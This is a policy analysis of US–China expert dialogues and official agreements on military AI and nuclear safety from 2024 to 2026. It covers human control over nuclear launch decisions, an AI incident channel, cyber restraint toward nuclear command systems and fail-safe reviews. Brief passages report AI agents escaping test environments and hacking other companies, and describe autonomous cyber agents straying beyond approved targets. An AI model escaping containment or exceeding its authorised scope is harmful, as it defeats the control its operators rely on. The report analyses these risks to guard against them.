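When a reporter in Lima asked how imminent the danger was, Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he was more worried that two countries with nuclear weapons and advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field. Sullivan called the statement a place to start, which is a reasonable defence of a modest agreement but also an admission that it required little of either country.

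### Did the experts influence the presidents?

The United States had held this position since 2022, so its agreement needs little explanation. In the month before Lima, the Biden administration also put its own prohibition into a national security memorandum, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes. It is harder to explain why China accepted the principle in November 2024 after declining to do so a year earlier. When reporters asked Sullivan, he said he could not speak to China's decision-making.

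The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could have helped by making the principle of human control look less American. If Beijing distrusted the principle because Washington had proposed it, support from Fu Ying's centre and from scholars at a Chinese military university might have reassured officials. This is the best argument that the dialogue influenced policy, and it fits the accounts of Chinese suspicion from Sullivan and in Lawfare, but no Chinese official has publicly confirmed it. Xiao said in January 2025 that the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts, but not that it had persuaded her government.

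Some of the 2024 statement's wording suggests that the experts influenced it. They limited their principle to the final decision, as Biden and Xi later did, whereas the American, British and French commitment of 2022 also covers the information behind that decision. China had apparently been among the states that objected to the broader wording in the draft American declaration on military AI of February 2023. The experts may therefore have shown American officials how broad a commitment China could accept.

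But Sullivan could have arrived at the narrower version without the experts. His June 2023 proposal was already about who authorises nuclear use, ten months before the experts published their view. The phrase "human control" was common in official documents by then, and negotiators who can't agree on a broad promise usually try a narrower one.

Several participants had access to officials and could carry ideas in either direction. Colin Kahl, who led the American team by the time of Lima, had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. That administration had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so Kahl may have brought its policy into the dialogue as easily as he conveyed the experts' ideas to officials. On the Chinese side, experts with government and military backgrounds may have agreed to the principle because they knew their superiors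 would not object.

The organisers make different claims about their own role. At the webinar, Kahl said only that the experts had agreed on the principle and were proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the dialogue, went much further and said that human control over nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is almost certainly wrong. The teams published two separate glossaries more than a year after Sullivan had announced his goal, and neither has an entry on nuclear command.

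Sullivan is the best-placed source who did not take part in the dialogue. He writes that the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies and an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. He calls Track Two talks valuable and wants them to continue, but does not credit them with producing the sentence. As the negotiator, he had a reason to emphasise his own work, but his account explains the outcome without relying on any contribution from the experts.

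China's behaviour also weakens the case. In September 2024, five months after the experts' view was published, China declined to endorse the Seoul text, which also dealt with AI and nuclear weapons. It may have objected to other parts of that text, or preferred to make any promise directly to Washington. Xi may also have wanted a visible result from his last summit with Biden, at a time when China was calling for a smooth transition to the next American administration. The agreement would have given him one without requiring any change to China's nuclear forces.

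### The dialogue in Thailand

Even if unofficial talks helped, the Brookings–Tsinghua group was not the only one discussing the subject. In May 2024, at about the time of the Geneva meeting, another group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand. For *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, DefenseScoop interviewed two of the Americans shortly before they left. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gave AI in nuclear command and control as one of his reasons for taking part. The other, a former senior official, spoke anonymously.

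This group had been discussing AI since about 2018. It began with definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, then moved to testing standards. Shanahan recalled that the two sides had been "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in writing. The exchanges could be tense. A Chinese official once proposed a safety level of 75 per cent and, when the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, asked whether the toll was one dead American. The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking.

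In one of the group's scenarios, an AI-enabled weapon from "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land" because of an error in its algorithm. Green-Land says it was an accident, but Blue-Land does not believe it. The participants concluded that a country's explanation would be credible only if it had tested the weapon thoroughly beforehand and could show others how. By 2024 they were drafting standards for such testing and for investigating accidents. These standards were much closer to what armed forces do than a principle about nuclear decisions is.

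The Thailand group's contact with officials is also better documented. Its American members met Pentagon staff from the policy and emerging technology offices before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the 2023 summit without Track Two dialogues, because someone had to make officials comfortable enough with the subject to recommend it to their leaders.

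This claim about the summit agenda is more convincing than the claim about the Lima sentence. Fu had publicly called for official talks in 2020, well before the two presidents agreed to hold them, and AI was then an unusual subject for diplomats. But the source was anonymous and had a stake in the answer, and Sullivan told PBS that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal for the presidents. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had also made AI a subject that any two leaders were likely to discuss. By 2023 officials had little need for experts to tell them AI was important, though the experts may well have shaped how they thought about it.

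On the public evidence, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may have contributed to the Lima statement but probably did not cause it. Its experts agreed on the principle of human control before the presidents did, and some of them could reach officials. But there is no public testimony that they changed anyone's mind in Beijing, and Sullivan's negotiations with Wang explain the result at least as well. Without the dialogue, the United States would still have asked for the commitment, and China could still have agreed without giving up much. A Chinese official's account of how Beijing reached its decision could change this judgment.

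The two governments had stated the principle publicly, but no procedure followed while Biden was in office. Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance Donald Trump would continue the work. During the transition he urged Trump's team to resume the AI talks, but it did not seem particularly interested.

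## Expert proposals and the 2026 US–China talks on AI

For two years after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI risks. The Brookings–Tsinghua experts kept meeting, and in September 2026 two of them published proposals for their governments. About two weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a communication channel for AI incidents, similar to one the two experts had proposed. American officials were probably already planning the channel when the proposals appeared, and the governments adopted almost none of the experts' other new proposals.

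### What Sisson and Jiang proposed

Melanie Sisson is a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang is an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese perspective, so the proposals are the authors' own, not terms the whole dialogue had agreed on. This summary follows AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

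Sisson wanted only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Experts had worked for years on keeping cyberattacks away from nuclear command, but autonomous software adds the possibility of an attack that neither government intended.

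Sisson's rule would still let a commander order such an attack. Its effect also depends on what counts as starting an attack. Suppose an officer approves a program to disable a telecommunications company's servers, and the program then moves on its own into a missile-warning network. A human would have started the operation without anyone choosing the nuclear target. Requiring human approval for each new target would prevent this, although cyber forces would probably object that it slowed them down too much.

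Jiang proposed explicit red lines under which AI would never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. Presidents Biden and Xi had more or less agreed to the first in Lima. Jiang also wanted protections around energy, finance and healthcare. The two authors want nearly the same rule on nuclear command, which is some evidence that experts from both countries could agree on it.

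Jiang's other two proposals were a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Without the definition, both countries could use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy, a risk already visible in the two glossaries of 2024. The hotline would be for cases where one country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. The first government could then explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

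### Three summits and their AI agreements

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 7 April, the American AI company Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this announcement the turning point for efforts to restart official talks. The announcement probably explains more of Washington's new interest in talks than any expert dialogue does.

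In Beijing the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but published no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use it to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and thought talks could start within four to eight weeks. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, China did not immediately confirm that timetable. Before the summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a broader agenda by calling for a "race to the top" on safety.

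Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Outside the numbered list, the ministry adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but it does not connect the memorandum with AI.

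The American account, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), records the same dialogue and channel but replaces "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI", the Trump administration's preferred term. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to this name, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be harmless, because the administration uses the term for AI in general. But many researchers reserve it for machines far more capable than people, which could leave a duty officer unsure whether the channel covers a faulty targeting program. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

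China's separate account of the presidents' September meeting includes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". The sentence covers far more technology than the Lima statement but is vaguer, because it doesn't specify which decisions a human has to make.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not present this as a joint commitment. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", in the broad Chinese sense, but Xinhua gives no sign that the plan will include AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that the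 two leaders differed publicly over how to govern AI.

A day later Bessent was more specific. He told the American business channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

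These two commitments are quite different. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor might react too slowly. A rule about any military decision could forbid that automatic mode, while a rule about launching major operations would allow it. The narrower rule would also allow a general to launch an offensive and then let software choose every target. Both versions require only that a human be "involved", which could mean less than being in control.

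Neither government put this agreement in a written statement after the talks. Bessent had just returned from Shenzhen and had worked on AI with Chinese officials for months, so he was well placed to know what the presidents discussed. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account. But Bessent was presenting the agreement as one of the trip's major achievements, which gave him a reason to make a general exchange sound like a commitment. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work.

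Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor the incident channel, so it is unclear how far the September agreements had progressed by then. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs will probably take up much of their time.

### What the governments adopted

Sisson and Jiang's proposals were more detailed than most of what experts had asked for earlier in the year. In January, for example, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called only for the two governments to resume official AI talks. The table compares these requests with what the governments had agreed by early December.

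| Expert request | Official result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Resume official AI talks (Zhao) | Agreed in May, with a named dialogue in September | Adopted |
| No AI decision to use nuclear weapons (Jiang) | The Lima statement covers it; the 2026 texts add only general words about human control | Adopted in 2024 |
| Military hotline for AI incidents (Jiang) | A channel for AI incidents, with no stated military role, and a planned military memorandum on crises in general | Partly adopted |
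| Human authority over AI-enabled cyberattacks on NC3 and key infrastructure (Sisson) | Nothing on cyberattacks | Absent |
| No autonomous attack on nuclear command (Jiang) | Nothing specific | Absent |
| Protections around energy, finance and healthcare (Jiang) | Nothing specific | Absent |
| Shared definition of meaningful human control (Jiang) | Both governments speak of human control or involvement without defining it | Absent |

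Bessent's account would change some of these rows if both governments confirmed it. A commitment to involve humans in every military decision would presumably cover a cyberattack on nuclear command. The narrower version of the commitment would cover such an attack only if the governments counted it as a major operation.

The governments accepted the requests that placed no new limits on their armed forces. An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong, whereas Sisson's rule and Jiang's red lines would prevent some incidents by limiting what cyber forces may do. Neither government seems eager for such limits. The week AsiaOne reported the proposals, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. In February, Lora Saalman of SIPRI had written that the two countries seemed to be building more AI into their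 nuclear systems and connected systems, despite their agreement on human control.

In July the industry analyst Paul Triolo hoped the talks would produce a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments defined red lines for cyber operations and military escalation. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander thought this was too ambitious for the next phase, and wanted technical specialists to exchange testing methods without negotiating. So far they have been right to doubt that the governments would define red lines, but they were too pessimistic about the crisis mechanism, at least on paper.

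They also thought the two governments had negotiated only the timing and setting of the Lima statement, since each already favoured the restraint for its own reasons. The same may be true of the 2026 statements on human control.

### Where the idea of a channel came from

Officials proposed the channel soon after the experts published. On the weekend of 19–20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that US officials proposed a mechanism there for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Sisson and Jiang's paper had been public for less than two weeks. Preparing a proposal for a presidential summit usually takes longer than that, so American officials were probably working on it before the paper came out.

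Other experts had already made similar suggestions in public. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS urged the two countries to set up "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". She warned that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning.

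This makes the wider expert discussion a more plausible source than the September paper. Xiao helps run the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and its participants could have described the idea to officials at any point. But the best-documented early advocates were Chinese, while American officials made the proposal in New York. The Chinese experts' support may have made the proposal easier for Beijing to accept, though no official from either country has publicly said so.

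Officials could easily have thought of the channel without the experts' help. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and the idea would occur to almost anyone worried about accidents between nuclear powers. AI accidents were also in the news, including cases in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. Bessent also explained the channel in different terms from the experts. He compared it to arrangements for "any cross-border activity" and spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency", as a finance minister might when describing banking supervision, whereas Sisson and Jiang had written about cyberattacks and nuclear command.

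The choice of negotiators also suggests that the experts were not the main source of the proposal. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, so an expert who wanted to connect the two subjects would know whom to brief. In Washington, responsibility for AI in national security is spread across several departments, and the Treasury took the lead. A proposal that came mainly from the experts would probably have gone through the Pentagon or the State Department, where people like Sisson have more contacts.

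### A poll on what is feasible

Shortly before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, published a poll of thirteen people in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety, mostly through Track Two dialogues. Kimmel asked them to rate twelve possible topics for official talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that talks would lead to meaningful progress) and on value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

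Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a feasibility above 50 per cent: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track Two group was more optimistic on nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, nuclear talks again scored well, as did biosecurity controls, risks from non-state actors, and the danger that AI models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

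The poll had only 13 respondents, all of them Kimmel's contacts or referrals. That is too few for a precise ranking, because one different respondent could move a topic above or below 50 per cent. The poll also included no former Chinese officials, who might have judged differently what Beijing would accept. Still, the gap between the groups is plausible. Former officials have seen talks with China collapse over unrelated disputes, and people who run unofficial dialogues would find it hard to continue if they expected no results.

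The September agreements mention neither nuclear risk nor open-source software, so if the former officials are right, the two governments have so far neglected their best opportunities. Nuclear risk is an obvious subject for the new dialogue because the governments have already agreed on a principle and need only work out what it means.

Kimmel also gives examples of how agreements with China have failed. China suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. A 2015 agreement against stealing commercial secrets by hacking depended on whether a government had acted with intent, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. An AI incident channel could have the same problem, because a government that has just suffered an attack must decide whether to believe that it was an accident, and a deliberate attacker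 would have good reason to claim that it was.

### Would anyone answer the hotline?

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist, treats the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures and argues that people should not judge the channel as arms control. Neither limits what either country may build or changes the balance of power between them, and neither has any means of verification or enforcement. By the standard of confidence-building, the channel would be worthwhile if it stopped even one side from misreading a single serious accident, though it can do that only if each side answers when the other calls.

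Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that this will happen. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had drifted across the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the existing military hotline, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. Freeman attributes such silences to a rigid hierarchy in which nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer", and a new line for AI would reach the same hierarchy.

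Jiang's version of the hotline partly answers this objection. In the balloon case, the Americans were calling to complain, and Beijing had little to gain by picking up. In Jiang's scenario, the government whose software has malfunctioned makes the call, and it has a strong interest in getting through before the other side retaliates. Chinese officers might therefore be willing to call even if they would not answer a complaint. But they would first have to know that their own software was responsible, and they would need permission to call.

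A phone call could come too late even if a country is willing to make it. Suppose American defensive software traces an intrusion to a Chinese server and disables the server within a minute. The server also carries data for a missile-warning site, and two minutes later Chinese software attacks American networks in response. If the Americans need twenty minutes to work out what has happened, a call cannot prevent this first exchange. It could still persuade Chinese commanders not to order a larger response, since people make that decision and take longer to do so. To prevent the first exchange, the two countries would have needed limits on the software beforehand, such as those Sisson proposed.

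An unreliable hotline may also be worse than none if officials count on it in a crisis and then take silence as a sign of guilt. The two governments could reduce that danger by testing the line regularly and agreeing on a few short messages in advance. Jiang's third message, that an incident is still under investigation, would be especially useful because either government could send it without admitting fault. Leaders could authorise duty officers to send it without waiting for a political decision. The planned military memorandum would be a sensible place for this rule, provided Xi is willing to let junior officers contact the Americans before he has been told of the incident.

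## Protecting nuclear command: cyber restraint and fail-safe reviews

A hotline helps only after software has entered the wrong network. Experts have proposed two ways to make nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) safer beforehand. The United States and China could agree to limit cyber operations against each other's NC3. Or each nuclear-armed state could check its own safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use in a *fail-safe review*, which needs no other state's consent. The reviews have got further than cyber limits in the United States, as would be expected if governments take up ideas more easily when they can act alone, but no Asian government appears to have promised one.

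### Why spying on nuclear command is dangerous

In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies began a joint study of cyber threats to nuclear command. They first made sure both governments would welcome it. The Americans consulted a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, and the Chinese consulted professors at the army's National Defense University and researchers at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The resulting study, *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), came out in English and Chinese after both teams had checked the translation word by word.

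Spying on a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) can give a state early warning of an attack or reassurance that none is coming. But an intruder who can watch a network from inside can often disable it too. As one veteran cyber operator put it, "when you are in, you are in". Defenders who find the intruder's software can't tell whether it is there to spy or to disable the network, and may assume the worst.

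Entanglement, the sharing of systems between conventional and nuclear forces, makes this worse. China may already use one command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles. The Pentagon is building a network to connect sensors and communications across all its forces, which officials expect to be "intertwined" with NC3. An intruder targeting only conventional forces could therefore enter a nuclear system by mistake. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, because cyber operators seldom talk to the people who run nuclear command and may know little about how a rival's system works.

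Perkovich and colleagues also found that the two sides judged Chinese spying differently. Chinese experts thought China was much weaker in cyberspace than the United States, and assumed Americans knew China's arsenal was too small to disarm them. They may therefore underestimate how grave a threat officials in Washington would consider a Chinese intrusion.

The study describes four dangerous situations: spying inside the core of NC3, spying in shared systems that support NC3 along with other functions, attacks on those shared systems during a conventional war, and malfunctions that a nervous government mistakes for an attack. The second is perhaps the most instructive, because it can lead to a crisis without anyone intending to interfere with nuclear forces. The study only outlines this case, but an invented example can show the steps.

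Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, American operators enter a Chinese military network to find out whether China is about to fire conventional missiles at a base in Japan. They don't know that the network also carries orders to nuclear units. Chinese technicians find the software and remove it, but can't be sure they have found every copy. Fearing that they will lose contact with their nuclear forces, Chinese leaders disperse mobile launchers and allow local commanders to fire if communications fail. American satellites then detect the launchers moving. American officials want to know whether China is preparing a nuclear attack, and the quickest way to find out may be to break into more of the network.

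Each government has acted defensively throughout, yet more people can now launch a nuclear weapon and both sides have new reasons to expect an attack.

### Limits that the experts considered

The most ambitious proposal was a promise not to enter the core of the other country's NC3. The two governments could agree on a general list of forbidden systems, or each could name some of its own. They could also keep their lists secret. A government that found an intruder would then tell the suspected country, which would be expected to withdraw.

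In the Taiwan example, this last version would give Beijing an alternative to dispersing its launchers. But Beijing's complaint would confirm to Washington that the network mattered to China's nuclear forces, and Beijing would have to take the withdrawal on trust.

A weaker proposal would require the leader who authorises nuclear use to approve any deliberate attack on NC3, including a cyberattack. The American operators in the example would not have needed that approval, because they were only spying and did not know what the network carried. The experts also considered a ban on attacking satellites that support nuclear command, and a duty for each government to control hackers who work for it or operate from its territory.

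Chinese participants generally welcomed a promise to stay out of core nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. They had little to lose, since they doubted that China could attack American NC3 as effectively as the United States could attack China's. American experts mostly found the idea inadvisable or impractical. They feared that it would weaken deterrence, doubted that China would keep its word and saw no good way to verify compliance. The Americans did want commitments on hackers, but the Chinese doubted that these were feasible in the political climate.

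The study also recommended official talks on cyber risks to NC3 and some sharing of information, which both governments would have to accept. Each government could take other steps on its own. Before a cyber operation, it could have political leaders, technical specialists, commanders, intelligence officials and lawyers examine the risks. The technical specialists, for instance, would ask whether the software might spread beyond its target, or whether an enemy could capture it and use it against the country that deployed it. Perkovich and colleagues concluded that the most feasible start was for each country to hold internal reviews and exercises and then brief its leaders, after which bilateral talks could follow. In a separate article, *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021), Perkovich and Levite urged both countries to act without waiting for each other.

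### What became of the study

In May 2026 Jiang wrote that the dialogue's points were "not reflected in US-China policy outcomes". This seems right, since neither the Lima statement of 2024 nor the published agreements of 2026 restrict cyber operations against NC3. The study did suggest a channel for messages of alarm and reassurance, and the governments agreed to an AI incident channel four months after Jiang's paper appeared. But several other experts had proposed something similar by then, so the channel is weak evidence that the study had an effect.

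Jiang's judgement covers only joint policy. Either government could have improved its internal oversight of cyber operations without telling anyone, and the study had recommended procedures that could stay secret.

The American experts themselves opposed the main restraint, which explains the outcome better than a lack of access does. Officials who depended on the intelligence were unlikely to be more willing to accept it. Trust was also very low. Jiang mentions American allegations about Chinese hacking campaigns known as "Typhoon", and a Chinese claim in October 2025 that the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's national time service since 2022. Access was probably not the problem, because both teams consulted their governments, and the Shanghai centre behind the study says it serves the highest levels of Chinese policymaking on cyberspace.

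### How AI agents change the problem

In 2021 Perkovich and colleagues worried mainly about AI inside NC3, where it could make complicated systems even harder for operators to understand. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, also change what an intruder can do. Jiang cites a report by the AI company Anthropic as evidence that traditional cyber defences are completely inadequate against attacks by agents, but admits that experts do not really understand how disruptive agents will be.

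A rule requiring a leader's approval has the same gap as Sisson's 2026 proposal on cyberattacks, because an agent can stray beyond its approved target. Likewise, a government can promise to withdraw on request only if it can find and recall its agent. Agents may also let more criminals and smaller states attempt difficult intrusions, leaving investigators with more suspects to consider when they have the least time. But defenders can also use agents to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

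Jiang wants the two countries to consider promising not to attack AI systems within each other's NC3, including by corrupting their data. Each country has a selfish reason to accept, since sabotaging the other's warning program could trigger a false alarm and prompt a real attack in return. But Jiang acknowledges that NC3 may run through many civilian and dual-use systems, which would make it hard to define what was off limits.

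### What a fail-safe review examines

In American usage, "fail-safe" first meant that a nuclear weapon stays safe if something in it fails. Experts now use it for all safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) gives examples from policy, procedure and engineering: a no-first-use policy, checks on one leader's authority to order a launch, and a device that destroys a missile after a mistaken launch. Reviewers can also study how armed forces screen the people who handle nuclear weapons.

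Reviewers might examine the use of AI by following one false alarm from the sensor to the head of state. They would ask what the software had filtered out, whether the duty officer could see the original data, and how many minutes remained when the head of state heard about the alarm. They could then recommend a second source of data or a longer pause before anyone raised the alert level.

The first American fail-safe review ran from 1990 to 1992. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, Sam Nunn, then chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, strongly supported it, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead it. Andreasen reports that Kirkpatrick's committee produced more than 50 steps. Most of the steps remain classified, and carrying them out took several years and two administrations.

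Nunn later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In March 2020 he proposed that every nuclear-armed state conduct a review, according to APLN's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific* (2025). In December 2021 Congress ordered the defence secretary to commission an independent review of American nuclear weapons and related systems. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* says the organisation worked with Congress on the requirement, and that the review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress.

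The evidence that outsiders influenced this decision is unusually good. Nunn made the proposal 21 months before the law, and few people outside government can have known the relevant committees better. The law required the Pentagon to conduct the review "in a manner similar to" Kirkpatrick's, the model Nunn was promoting. Congress might have ordered a check anyway, since a Pentagon advisory board had warned in 2013 that most nuclear systems had never been fully assessed against the most capable hackers. Still, NTI's campaign probably shaped what Congress asked for. But Nunn was a former senator lobbying former colleagues, which is much easier than persuading a rival's government through a dialogue.

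The second review also examined threats from AI, but its findings remain secret. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*, a summary of a May 2026 meeting, says the Biden administration published nothing from the review to avoid discouraging other countries from starting their own. Officials feared that even a partial release would make those countries think they had to publish theirs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the review changed. In October 2025 NTI was still planning to encourage the US government to implement the findings, so at least some had probably not been implemented by then.

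### Three meetings in Beijing

NTI and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) held their first fail-safe dialogue with Chinese experts in October 2024, hosted by the Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank. Serving and former Chinese officials took part, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). Participants agreed that every nuclear-armed state would benefit from an internal review, and that no state should have to share its results or accept foreign inspectors. They thought AI, cyber threats and new nuclear systems could together leave leaders with even less time to decide.

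Participants had trouble translating "fail-safe" into Chinese. One candidate meant managing the consequences of a nuclear weapons accident, while others referred to preventing a loss of control or unintentional use. The choice could affect what a Chinese review covered. Officials told to manage consequences might plan the cleanup after an accident and never examine the warning software that could cause a mistaken launch. The participants recommended using Chinese military terms, which political and military leaders would find clearer than academic language. Two months later Zhu Junwei, who directs American studies at Grandview, publicly supported the idea of a fail-safe review. In *Nuclear Fail-Safe*, Zhu (2024) called it "an opportunity for the world".

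Nunn helped lead a more senior delegation to Beijing in October 2025. The delegation, which included James Ellis, a retired admiral who had commanded American nuclear forces, met representatives of China's foreign ministry and the China Institute of Atomic Energy, NTI reported. According to NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*, the organisers planned to promote a fail-safe review in China, seek a statement on fail-safe from China and the United States or from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and raise the dialogue to Track 1.5. The plan mentions an invitation for Americans to attend an arms control forum that China's defence ministry would host in Changsha in 2026. The participants also agreed that AI and other new technologies could create weaknesses in nuclear systems and lead to mistaken use.

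NTI reported that in February 2026, 75 senior figures from 21 countries asked the five governments for a joint statement connected to that spring's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. The conference ended without a final document. NTI's account of its next visit to Beijing mentions no statement on fail-safe by the five governments.

That visit took place on 9 and 10 November 2026, ten days before the Shenzhen summit. NTI's new president, Christine Wormuth, led a group that included a researcher from GovAI, an AI governance organisation. The two sides worked on principles for fail-safe reviews and compared views on how AI might create new nuclear risks, but NTI did not report those views. NTI described the Chinese participants as experts and former officials. Unless that description left out some serving officials, the planned move to Track 1.5 had not happened, and the Chinese group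 may have been further from government than in the two earlier years.

NTI has also started a two-year project with the Shanghai Institutes on managing US–China competition. The 2021 study and the fail-safe campaign now share a Chinese partner, which could make it easier for Chinese experts to consider cyber restraint and internal reviews together.

### Pakistani doubts

NTI, APLN and the University of Lahore held an online workshop for former officials and experts from Pakistan and the United States in March 2025. The Americans said that reviews should be done by people who are not currently running any part of the nuclear forces, and that staff should be able to report weaknesses without fear of punishment. Pakistani participants wanted safety measures to also cover threats from AI and cyber technology.

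But the Pakistanis thought that only bilateral or multilateral measures could make fail-safe credible. NTI's summary of the workshop, which has the same title as the later one, records their reasoning. A government has to keep secret any weaknesses its review finds, so that nobody exploits them. But if it keeps everything secret, it can't prove to a rival that it held a review at all. The Americans replied that each government could decide how much to disclose. This protects a country's secrets but doesn't help convince its rival.

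The second workshop, in May 2026, was a Track 1.5 meeting. Participants worried that AI and other new technologies would shorten the time for decisions. They wanted reviewers to examine how people misread information or work with machines, as well as technical faults. They suggested a smaller, "modular" review, which would examine one technology and how it interacts with the rest of the nuclear system. AI was an obvious candidate. They thought American officials might update the AI section of their recent review, because the technology had changed so much since 2024.

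Pakistan might find a modular review easier to accept. According to NTI's summary, only a few people there can see the risks across the whole nuclear system from day to day. A full review would require institutions to reveal their weaknesses to a single team, while a modular one could begin with a single program.

The summary also says that Pakistan's arrangements already include some of the scrutiny that a fail-safe review would provide. That may be true, but it also gives Pakistani officials a diplomatic way to decline further steps. The organisers agreed to discuss a joint work programme before another full meeting in 2027.

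### Has any Asian state agreed to a review?

Apparently, neither China, India nor Pakistan has publicly committed to a fail-safe review. NTI and APLN report no such commitment, and both would have every reason to announce one. In May 2026 Jiang was still recommending that China strengthen its reviews. The European Leadership Network runs similar meetings in France and Britain. Its *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) concedes that nobody can guarantee that other nuclear-armed states will take up the idea.

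A government could hold a review in secret, and the organisers have repeatedly told participants that they need not disclose one. NTI's campaign might therefore succeed without anyone outside the government knowing.

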